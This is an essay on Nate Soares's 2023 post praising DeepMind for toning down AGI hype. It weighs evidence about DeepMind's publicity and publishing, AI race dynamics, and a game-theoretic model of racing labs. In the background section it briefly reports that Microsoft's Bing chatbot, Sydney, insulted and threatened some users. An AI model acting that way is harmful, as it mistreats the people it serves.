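# Nate Soares's "Hooray for stepping out of the limelight" and DeepMind's restraint about publicity

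## What Soares wrote in April 2023

*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023) is a post of about 400 words by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Soares applauds DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, for apparently having stopped promoting its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He thinks the world is better off with less of what he calls hype, which is publicity that makes progress in AI look exciting and so draws attention, talent and money to it.

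LessWrong's *Virtue of Silence* page lists the post as published at 2:45 UTC on 1 April 2023, which was still the evening of 31 March in California. Soares was serious, and the people who replied took him seriously, though several people posted April Fools' jokes on the forum that day.

### The author, the laboratory and the moment

Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Malo Bourgon's *Written statement* to a US Senate forum (2023) describes MIRI as a research nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI's *Our Team* page credits Soares as the main author of most of its "agent foundations" agenda, a programme of theoretical work on how a highly capable AI could have goals that people can specify and correct. MIRI (2023) later announced that Bourgon had taken over as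 chief executive, on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June, and that Soares had moved from executive director to president. Soares therefore wrote the post during the handover.

Demis Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive at the time. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, he wrote that DeepMind launched in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Hassabis stayed in charge until August 2026, when he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

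In early 2023 DeepMind was still a separate unit, but it was working more and more with the rest of Alphabet. Alphabet had told investors that, for this reason, it would report DeepMind under corporate costs from the first quarter instead of among its "Other Bets", the ventures it reports separately from Google. Less than three weeks after Soares's post, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

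AI had drawn a lot of public attention in the months before the post. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Users discovered its internal code name, Sydney, and it insulted and threatened some of them. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. In the last days of that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. LessWrong users had been arguing about his article for about two days when Soares posted.

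### The argument, claim by claim

The post moves quickly and packs several claims together, some of them into subordinate clauses. Taken apart, they come to seven:

1. From about 2013 to 2016 DeepMind was "at the forefront of hype around AGI". Soares gives no example.
2. DeepMind hyped its work less after that. Soares does give an example here: AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, which he thinks DeepMind could have promoted much harder. (Commenters disputed whether AlphaStar had succeeded well enough to boast about.)
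3. DeepMind probably did this on purpose. Soares sees a "very solid chance" of it but offers no evidence, and he supplies a rival explanation himself: DeepMind concentrated less on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and its results may have been harder to hype.
4. Keeping quiet probably hurt DeepMind's position against its competitors. He leaves this as a bare statement.
5. Hype draws attention and investment to capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. This gets half a sentence.
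6. The world is not well placed to use AGI in ways that make things better. Soares doesn't argue for this either, though he and his colleagues had been doing so elsewhere for years.
7. So, insofar as DeepMind held back deliberately, it deserves applause.

So there is one piece of evidence for seven claims, and readers disputed that evidence in the thread. This is a minor weakness in a thank-you note to people who mostly share Soares's premises, but it matters for anyone who doesn't share them. It matters most for the link between hype and an AI race, in which each developer moves faster, and may take less care, because it fears that others will get ahead.

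Soares never quite says that hype feeds a race. The only thing he describes as feeding one is research that spreads beyond the organization that did it. He would rather people worked where their findings stay private than let those findings contribute to "an arms race that I expect would kill literally everyone". He writes that hype brings in attention and investment. The reader has to infer that more money leads to more competitors, and more competitors to more haste. Those steps are plausible, but Soares gives no case in which they happened.

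Soares's claim about intent matters because he is giving DeepMind credit, and people don't usually earn credit for an accident. If hype speeds up a race, less hype helps whether DeepMind planned it or just had nothing flashy to show. His claim that DeepMind gave something up also supports giving it credit, since restraint is stronger evidence of a company's motives when it loses the company ground to its rivals.

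He gives the credit in public because this kind of restraint, he writes, is not very visible and is easy to miss. Scott Alexander, a blogger whose essays circulate widely on LessWrong, had argued more generally in his 2013 essay *The Virtue of Silence* that people who practise other virtues are praised for them, or at least attacked by the right enemies, while nobody finds out about the person who chose to say nothing. A commenter on Soares's post suggested a LessWrong tag for the subject, and another commenter created one the same day. LessWrong lists two posts under the tag, Alexander's and Soares's, with a note that the others "were (wisely) not written".

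### Four ways of being quiet

Soares's post touches on at least four ways a laboratory can be quiet, but doesn't always distinguish them. A laboratory can be quiet in one of these ways without being quiet in another.

The kind that Soares sets out to praise is less hype. In his words, DeepMind had been avoiding "making AGI capabilities seem sexy".

He also praises less publication, meaning that a laboratory keeps back findings others could build on, whether or not anyone would have promoted them. He suspects that DeepMind had been withholding some of its research, and he also applauds various other laboratories that he says had been avoiding both hype and publication. One commenter gave the example of Anthropic, which in that commenter's view could have hyped its Claude model and didn't. Soares's one specific complaint is about DeepMind's publication of the 2022 paper known as Chinchilla.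 The paper showed that developers had been building language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computing power.

Chinchilla illustrates why hype and publication should be considered separately. A competitor who reads a finding like that can use it to train its next model, whether or not DeepMind issued a press release. Hassabis said in an interview that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing would be wrong, since less scrupulous firms could use the result to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. He said DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

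Soares also favored this kind of silence for some work that most people count as safety research. Two days after the DeepMind post, he published another post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, about research into what goes on inside AI models. *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* reports his argument that researchers should keep this work private, or share it only within a limited group, once it reveals enough to advance capabilities significantly. He didn't think the field was close to that point yet.

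Later deployment, meaning that a company waits longer before releasing a system to users, is mainly background in the post. Soares contrasts DeepMind's conduct with "big public releases like ChatGPT and Sydney and GPT-4", but he never explicitly thanks DeepMind for holding products back, though he could have. When the Swiss newspaper NZZ asked Hassabis about ChatGPT, he answered that Google and DeepMind were researching similar language systems and had not released them for testing. Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled an interview from a few weeks before ChatGPT came out in which Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things".

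Soares does not want AI companies to stay silent about danger. His own institute, MIRI, was shifting its focus towards broad public communication, including a TED talk and Yudkowsky's TIME article, and described its leadership changes as coinciding with that shift. Soares wanted the laboratories to speak up as well. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a post, which Soares helped to edit and whose main points he endorsed, praising OpenAI for publishing its plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had one and had made it public, and they challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same. Soares's praise for DeepMind's quietness is therefore about publicity for what its systems can do, and he would still like the company to say more about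 how it plans to keep them safe.

### The caveats

Soares qualifies his praise in a closing parenthesis that takes up about a quarter of the post. He writes that DeepMind could do "significantly better" at not publishing research that advances capabilities, and that he was sad to see Chinchilla come out. He thinks it could do better on hype too. He would recommend that DeepMind stop capabilities research altogether until people understand alignment much better, and he does not want his applause for one act to be taken as an endorsement of the company's operations. He ends by repeating that his praise is conditional. His "primary guess" is that DeepMind made at least some explicit attempt to avoid hype, and he applauds it insofar as that is true.

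Earlier in the post, Soares gives individuals similarly structured advice. He recommends against doing AGI capabilities research, but for those who will do it regardless, he recommends places that are more likely to keep the results private. This makes more sense as a ranking, with not doing the work first and doing it privately a distant second, than as a recruiting notice for secretive laboratories. Later that day, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, published a post about how easily readers confuse rankings with endorsements. According to *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*, his point was that on controversial subjects, people often hear "X is worse than Y" as an endorsement of bringing about Y to avoid X. Soares's parenthesis seems to be an attempt to prevent that misreading.

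One commenter raised a different objection to the advice, arguing that sorting all research into capabilities and alignment is too crude. The commenter gave the example of someone developing more interpretable methods in order to make systems more capable, which is strictly capabilities research but would probably still help alignment a lot. The commenter had met several people who reflexively dismissed such work. The objection seems right, and Soares himself concedes that the categories overlap when he worries about interpretability. But it applies to his career advice and barely affects his praise for avoiding hype.

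In the same parenthesis, Soares writes that DeepMind could do better at avoiding hype, "as noted in the comments", so he must have written or revised at least that sentence after the first replies came in. He posted the same text, under his username So8res, on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. That copy includes the phrase about the comments, though it has no comments.

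### Reception

LessWrong readers liked the post. Its score has ranged from 283 to 289 points, with 26 comments by the later counts. Points are votes weighted by each voter's standing on the site, so the score doesn't show how many people voted. The post ranks third on LessWrong's list for April 2023, 13 points ahead of a copy of Yudkowsky's TIME article. It did respectably on the EA Forum, with 103 points, but drew no discussion there.

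The post's standing had faded by the time of LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on which of a year's posts have lasted. A commenter on the post had wondered whether it would reach the top fifty, and by points it did, ranking forty-second among LessWrong's posts from 2023. But nobody reviewed it, and it is not among the 200 or so posts in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, where another of Soares's 2023 posts came second.

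Summaries of the post tended to keep its praise but omit its caveats. The two-sentence entry in *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* includes Soares's suspicion that DeepMind acted on purpose, but leaves out Chinchilla, the call to stop capabilities research and the admission that DeepMind could do better on hype. In the comment thread, readers who disagreed mostly doubted that DeepMind had been all that quiet, or that it had chosen to be.

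## Whether DeepMind had become quieter, and whether it meant to

One commenter asked Soares what DeepMind had done to stir up excitement between 2013 and 2016 that it hadn't done since. Another commenter gave two examples, both about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind had pitted it against a top player in a heavily publicised event, and there was a documentary about it, which this commenter believed was the only one DeepMind had made about its results.

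### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

The event was a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016, in which AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for a biography, spoke about the match in 2026 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said DeepMind brought in "all the media they can find" and put up a $1 million prize to add to the excitement. IBM had caused a sensation in 1997 when its Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. DeepMind wanted ten times the attention, and Mallaby thinks it pretty much got it.

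This supports Soares's description of DeepMind as loud, though his dates are slightly off. In May 2017, AlphaGo played another showpiece match, in Wuzhen, China, and beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none.

DeepMind's next big game was StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that in December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to none. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them in a live video broadcast. During the broadcast, MaNa played a version of AlphaStar that could see only about one screen of the map at a time, and beat it by exploiting a glaring flaw in how it managed its units.

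Viewers then argued about whether the earlier games had been fair. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed. Its average pace was lower than MaNa's, but it played fastest in battles. In every game it won against MaNa, it sustained nearly 500 or more actions a minute for at least five seconds, while human professionals in combat mostly peaked at 200 to 350.

DeepMind slowed AlphaStar down and, from July 2019, let it play anonymously on StarCraft II's European servers against people who had agreed that they might face it. The final version ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It couldn't beat the best player in the world, but DeepMind declared the challenge complete and published the work in *Nature* that October. Dave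 Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar very impressive but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

A live broadcast and a *Nature* paper are more publicity than most research gets. Soares is right that DeepMind could have done more, since it held no million-dollar match against the champion. But the secrecy doesn't help his case much. Playing anonymously kept the trial blind, so that opponents wouldn't change their play because they knew they faced a machine. Holding back a result for a big announcement is also a way of getting publicity, and DeepMind had done this in its louder years. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't reveal this until January 2016, together with a *Nature* paper.

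One commenter was "certain" that DeepMind didn't brag about AlphaStar because it hadn't quite succeeded. It never played an official series against the best player, and grandmaster-level players could beat it once they got used to it. The commenter also thought AlphaStar had no strategic ability, because DeepMind had trained several versions that each carried out one plan without scouting the enemy's army. A second commenter replied that Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, had shown AlphaStar checking for a few particular enemy buildings, though he also said it was bad at scouting. The second commenter agreed that the project had fallen short of DeepMind's hopes, and added that AlphaStar took so long to train, and the game changed so often, that getting it to AlphaGo's level would have cost too much.

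In a further reply, a commenter objected to the word "certain". To know why DeepMind kept quiet, you would need a lot of inside knowledge from the people who made the decision, and a lot of trust in them. If DeepMind really was trying to reduce hype, it might even have publicized a result less because it thought the result was more important. The objection is right, and it applies to Soares too, since he cites no inside knowledge either. But the order of events fits disappointment rather well, because DeepMind publicized AlphaStar most in January 2019, before critics had studied the games, and less once they had. AlphaStar is weak evidence for deliberate restraint, and it is the only example Soares gives.

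### Gato and other counterexamples

Another commenter doubted that DeepMind had been quiet at all in recent years. The commenter cited Gato, a single model trained on many different tasks, and AlphaCode, which writes computer programs. The commenter also cited, as weaker examples, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Flamingo, which answers questions about images.

Gato is the hardest of these to reconcile with Soares's post. DeepMind presented it in May 2022 as a "generalist" that could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Gato paper, tweeted "The game is over!" and argued that reaching AGI was now mostly a matter of making models like Gato bigger and better. MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually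 cool* describes the excited press coverage that followed, including reports that DeepMind was "on the verge" of human-level AI.

One researcher's tweet isn't company policy, and two of his co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, would not say whether Gato was heading towards AGI when the magazine asked them. But DeepMind chose the word "generalist", and the article suggests this may have invited the hype. The label was an odd choice if DeepMind had spent years trying not to make AGI look exciting.

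DeepMind promoted AlphaFold heavily, announcing in the summer of 2022 that it had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins. That publicity matters less here because it mostly made AI look exciting as a tool for biology, while Soares was worried about excitement over AGI.

The same commenter cited a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions, about which AI laboratories had the most buzz on Twitter. DeepMind had made the top three for 2022, and bettors expected it to come second in 2023. The commenter admitted that this wasn't a fully objective measure. It also measures how much other people talked about DeepMind rather than how much DeepMind promoted itself.

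According to another reply, OpenAI's publicity strategy was not much worse than DeepMind's, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT with little more than a blog post and a nice interface, and the hype came because ChatGPT was really useful. If so, DeepMind was quiet in early 2023 partly because it had no chatbot that the public could try.

Soares is probably right that DeepMind staged fewer spectacles after AlphaGo, and by April 2023 it was clearly attracting less attention than OpenAI. A steady policy of playing down AGI is much harder to see, given DeepMind's handling of Gato less than a year earlier.

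### What each explanation predicts

Soares considers two reasons for the quiet: deliberate restraint, and research whose results were harder to hype. Other explanations appear in the comment thread and in later accounts of the company. All these explanations can be partly true, but they predict different behaviour from DeepMind.

| Explanation | What DeepMind would do if it were the main one |
|---|---|
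| Concern about risk | Hold back most on its strongest and most general systems, even at a cost to itself |
| Disappointing results | Promote its successes and go quiet about projects that fall short |
| A research bet away from language models | Have little to show in language, while still promoting its other work |
| Google's fear for its reputation | Publish research, but keep error-prone chatbots away from users |
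| Commercial secrecy | Withhold whatever competitors could copy, while advertising its products |

There is good evidence for the research bet. In Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis gives two reasons he doubted language models. He thought a machine needed to act in the world to understand it, as a person learns what weight is by picking things up. He also thought human experience was far too varied for internet text to capture. He now says he misjudged both.

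Mallaby gave the dates in UX Magazine's interview *Inside The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis was unimpressed by OpenAI's first two GPT models, in 2018 and 2019, and thought the approach was a dead end. He changed his mind in 2020, when GPT-3 gave answers that he could no longer dismiss as regurgitation. The bet can therefore explain why DeepMind said little about language models before 2020, but it explains less well why DeepMind still said little in 2021, when it had a very good language model of its own.

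### Gopher

A commenter on Soares's post wrote that DeepMind had surpassed GPT-3 in the year GPT-3 came out, then kept quiet about it for another full year. The model was Gopher, and the dates are correct. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives December 2020 as the model's date and was published in December 2021.

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Rae and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks. They could compare it with the best published result by an earlier language model on 124 of these, and it did better on 100. Gopher scored 60.0% on a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%, and 71.6% on a high-school reading test, compared with GPT-3's 46.8%. Its gains over earlier models were much smaller in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and on some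 of those tasks it did worse.

Disappointment can't explain a year of silence about results like these. Another commenter attributed the silence to DeepMind "failing at capabilities". That may have been true by 2023, when its best model was rumoured to be well behind GPT-4, but it was not true of Gopher.

But some of the silence was probably just the time it took to do the research and write it up. A year is not very long to prepare a paper of this size. Rae and colleagues compare Gopher with models that other companies announced in 2021 and with forecasts from that September, so they were still working on the paper in the autumn. DeepMind also released a study of 21 ethical risks from language models on the same day as the Gopher paper.

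The paper's contents are also hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping capabilities research private. Rae and colleagues describe the model's architecture, its training settings and the mix of text they used. They include a section of lessons learned, with advice for "future groups" on a numerical shortcut that had hurt Gopher's performance. They withheld the dataset and wrote that they would not make the model publicly available. DeepMind delayed publishing its findings but then published them in detail, and Chinchilla followed a few months later.

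Gopher is better evidence of restraint in deployment. The commenter who raised it argued that a product-focused DeepMind could have started selling access to a language model at any time, on an equal footing with OpenAI. DeepMind chose not to. *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), Fortune's report on the launch, quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, as saying of commercialising Gopher, "That's not the focus right now." Vinyals told Kahn that DeepMind saw language as one part of a broader portfolio of approaches. Both remarks suggest that DeepMind was prioritising other research, and neither is about danger.

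DeepMind may not have known what it was giving up. Mallaby told his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind believed it was way ahead when OpenAI started, and wasn't really worried until ChatGPT. This weakens an argument Soares needs, that the damage to DeepMind's competitive position is a reason to admire the company. The damage may well have been real, but if DeepMind thought it could stay quiet without harming its position, its quietness is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety.

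### What Hassabis said

The best evidence that concern about risk played a part comes from Hassabis. In an interview on 1 July 2022, which a commenter quoted in the thread, he said large models were "not ready" to deploy at scale and that "we don't understand them well enough yet". He wanted better tools for analysing them, guard rails on what they could do, and answers to ethical questions, such as whether an AI system should always announce that it is one. He was very confident that the tools would come. He said this five months before ChatGPT was released, so he wasn't making excuses for falling behind.

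He had also talked about going further. On a DeepMind podcast about a year before Soares's post, the presenter Hannah Fry asked him whether the company had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he answered. He said that as AI approached what he called a grey zone, it might be best to stop pushing performance and bring in the world's best mathematicians to prove things about the limits of these systems. He was describing what he might do later, and his answer did not commit DeepMind to anything in 2022.

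Hassabis's interview in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023) is more mixed than its headline suggests. He urged competitors to be careful, and compared some of them to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He also said that DeepMind might release its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a private test that year. DeepMind was holding Sparrow back to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources. The delay was both caution, as Hassabis called it, and product development.

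His most revealing comments to Time were about sharing research. He said DeepMind might soon have to change its approach because of "the freeloaders, or people who are reading but not contributing". He included nation states among them, though he declined to name any, and suggested that the industry might need to stop publishing openly. Worry about hostile governments could be about safety, but the complaint about freeloaders is mainly about competition, since it would apply just as well to a harmless technology. DeepMind's ethics board did consider a safety argument against publishing Chinchilla, but the company published it anyway.

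A commenter on Soares's post was "pretty confident" that DeepMind had reduced its publishing on purpose. The commenter had also heard from a DeepMind employee that the leadership, including Hassabis, was now much more focused on products and profits, at least in how it talked. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with DeepMind publishing less to protect commercial secrets.

Hassabis's remarks are about releasing systems, sharing research and perhaps one day pausing development. He does not say in any of them that DeepMind toned down its publicity to avoid drawing people into AGI work, which is what Soares was applauding.

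### The chatbots Google held back

Google had working chatbots in 2022 but didn't release them, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's interview with the technology show TBPN. Google worried that the chatbots' hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of such mistakes than Google had assumed.

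Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, has also said that Google had such a system, and claims in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'* that Google came close to launching a chatbot before OpenAI did. LaMDA was Google's model rather than DeepMind's, so the episode is better evidence about the parent company than about the laboratory Soares was praising. Still, it shows that a company can hold back a powerful system for reasons unrelated to an AI race. From outside, this would have looked much like the restraint Soares hoped for.

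### If the motive was mixed

All five explanations are probably true in part. Hassabis's statements from before ChatGPT are good evidence that worry about risk affected what DeepMind released, but there is little evidence that it affected how much DeepMind promoted AGI.

DeepMind's motive may not change the effect on the AI race, but Soares's praise depends on DeepMind having chosen to be quiet. On this evidence, DeepMind deserves some credit for its caution about deployment and rather less for avoiding hype.

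The motive matters most for predicting what DeepMind would do next. A company that holds back chatbots to protect its reputation will stop once it learns that users forgive mistakes, and Google learned that very quickly from ChatGPT. A laboratory that is quiet about language models because it has bet on other research will stay quiet only until it changes its bet. Commercial secrecy can last much longer, and the stricter publication rules that journalists reported at DeepMind in 2025 fit this motive, but it gives a company no reason to be modest about its products. Only concern about risk should make a laboratory more restrained as its systems become more powerful.

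Even sincere concern may not be enough to sustain restraint. In Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby says that Hassabis would be happy for governments to regulate every laboratory, including his own, but does not want to constrain himself while his competitors get ahead. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind's restraint was likely to last only while its leaders thought they could maintain it without falling behind, and by April 2023 OpenAI had given them reason to think they couldn't.

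## Whether publicity speeds a race, and what silence costs

If DeepMind's leaders would hold back only while they could keep up, then anything that speeds up their rivals also makes DeepMind less careful. Soares thinks hype does this, but he skips most of the steps. Filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A laboratory shows off a result, and people who see it conclude that AGI is closer, or worth more, than they had thought.
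2. Investors put money into similar work, and talented researchers move into it.
3. New competitors start up, and existing ones go faster.
4. Taking time over safety now costs each developer more, because someone else may get there first.

A race can start without promotion. Rivals may learn about the work privately, or a product may be so useful that nobody needs to promote it. Avoiding hype helps only to the extent that hype is what draws people in.

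### OpenAI's founding

OpenAI exists partly because of DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI announced itself that December.

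AlphaGo can't have prompted OpenAI's founding, since DeepMind kept the program's first win over a professional secret until the month after OpenAI was founded. Musk didn't need press coverage to know about DeepMind, because he had invested in it and had tried to buy it. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Musk also attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and Hassabis felt that Musk had used what he heard there to double-cross him. Private knowledge probably contributed more than hype to OpenAI's founding.

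The emails support Soares better on talent. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top people, and he wanted it to mention $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his whole team "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk and Hassabis had already competed in person for Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. A few weeks after the launch, Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes".

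Hype may also have made OpenAI hurry after it was founded. In February 2016, less than a month after the AlphaGo news, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told OpenAI to offer recruits more money. He didn't mention AlphaGo, so the timing only suggests a link. These emails show no sign that the founders were cutting corners on safety, which Altman had called "a first-class requirement".

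Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main backer, was less impressed by game-playing AI. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Scott (2019), admits he had been highly dismissive while the laboratories competed over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". He now thought that was a mistake. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, and that Google's AI was already improving its search results and Gmail's autocomplete. Fortune (2024) credits this exchange with kick-starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

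This is a problem for Soares's argument, because game-playing spectacles are the sort of hype he has in mind. They failed to persuade one of the world's richest potential investors, which was instead persuaded by language models that worked in products. Other investors may have been easier to excite.

### Google's code red

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared an internal emergency, a "code red", over the threat to Google's search business. Google already had chatbots, so the alarm was about ChatGPT's popularity rather than its technology. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

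This episode is the best evidence that competition makes it harder to be cautious. Weeks after ChatGPT came out, The New York Times reported on a Google presentation that set out a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews of AI products. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing them. Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months later.

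A useful product caused nearly all of this. But Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had one but hadn't released it. Its silence didn't stop the race from speeding up, because OpenAI acted on the rumour.

### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, the roles reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. About two weeks later, Altman declared his own code red, delaying projects such as advertising so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

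GPT-5.2 was mostly finished before Altman's code red memo, so its release is a less clear case of a race than it looks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks before its release. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that it was a response to Gemini 3 but said that the code red had helped with the release. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*, writes that the extra resources sped it up. Gemini 3 probably brought the release forward a little.

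OpenAI also uses the phrase "code red" quite freely. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described code reds as a way to get staff to focus on one thing. Altman said there had been another earlier that year over the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and he expected one or two a year "for a long time".

The effects of promotion and usefulness are hard to separate here. Gemini 3 did well on standard tests, and Google could offer it to a huge audience. But Altman later indicated that it had hurt ChatGPT's numbers less than OpenAI had feared, according to Windows Central. So OpenAI was reacting partly to how strong Gemini looked, and hype could have added to that impression.

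Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and the Sora video app in order to improve ChatGPT. If that is right, a race for users took effort away from the research that Soares fears most. The pause was probably temporary, since OpenAI needs ChatGPT's revenue to pay for its computing power. There is also no good evidence that OpenAI cut safety work to release GPT-5.2, and Simo said the company had followed its safety procedures.

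### What forecasters expected from a quieter GPT-4

OpenAI had tried to predict this kind of effect before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, has a section on "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their track records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing features of the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

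The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The second prediction is the most direct support for Soares's view that hype matters, and it comes from a company he was contrasting with DeepMind. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, and it didn't wait another six.

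The support is fairly thin, though. OpenAI doesn't say how many forecasters it asked or how large an effect they expected, and it calls its approach experimental. It also warns, based on its own recent launches, that quiet communications may do little "when novel accessible capabilities are concerned", meaning that people who can try something new for themselves will publicize it.

The commenter who objected that ChatGPT's hype came from its usefulness quoted this passage as evidence. The objection is a good one, and Google's code red supports it, but it limits Soares's argument without refuting it. Toning down the publicity can still work for a result that the public can't try, as was the case with Gopher for a year. Once a laboratory has a product that people want, delaying its release matters much more than announcing it modestly.

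### A model of the race

Hype could also make a race more dangerous by revealing to rivals how close they are to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

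A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* at 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and with *e* at 0, the team doesn't care who wins. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it does. Armstrong and his co-authors work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

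Suppose µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, more information increases the danger. When both can see each other's capability, the leader cuts its precautions until the other team no longer finds it worthwhile to take the risk needed to overtake. At this level of enmity, the leader's safety equals the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

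DeepMind could not achieve the 0% in the first row by keeping quiet, because a laboratory knows a good deal about its own capability whatever it tells the press. The fairer comparison is between 33% and 42%. That is a real difference, but adding three more teams does far more damage. If publicity is dangerous, it may be mainly because it attracts new competitors, which the model can't capture because it fixes the number of teams in advance.

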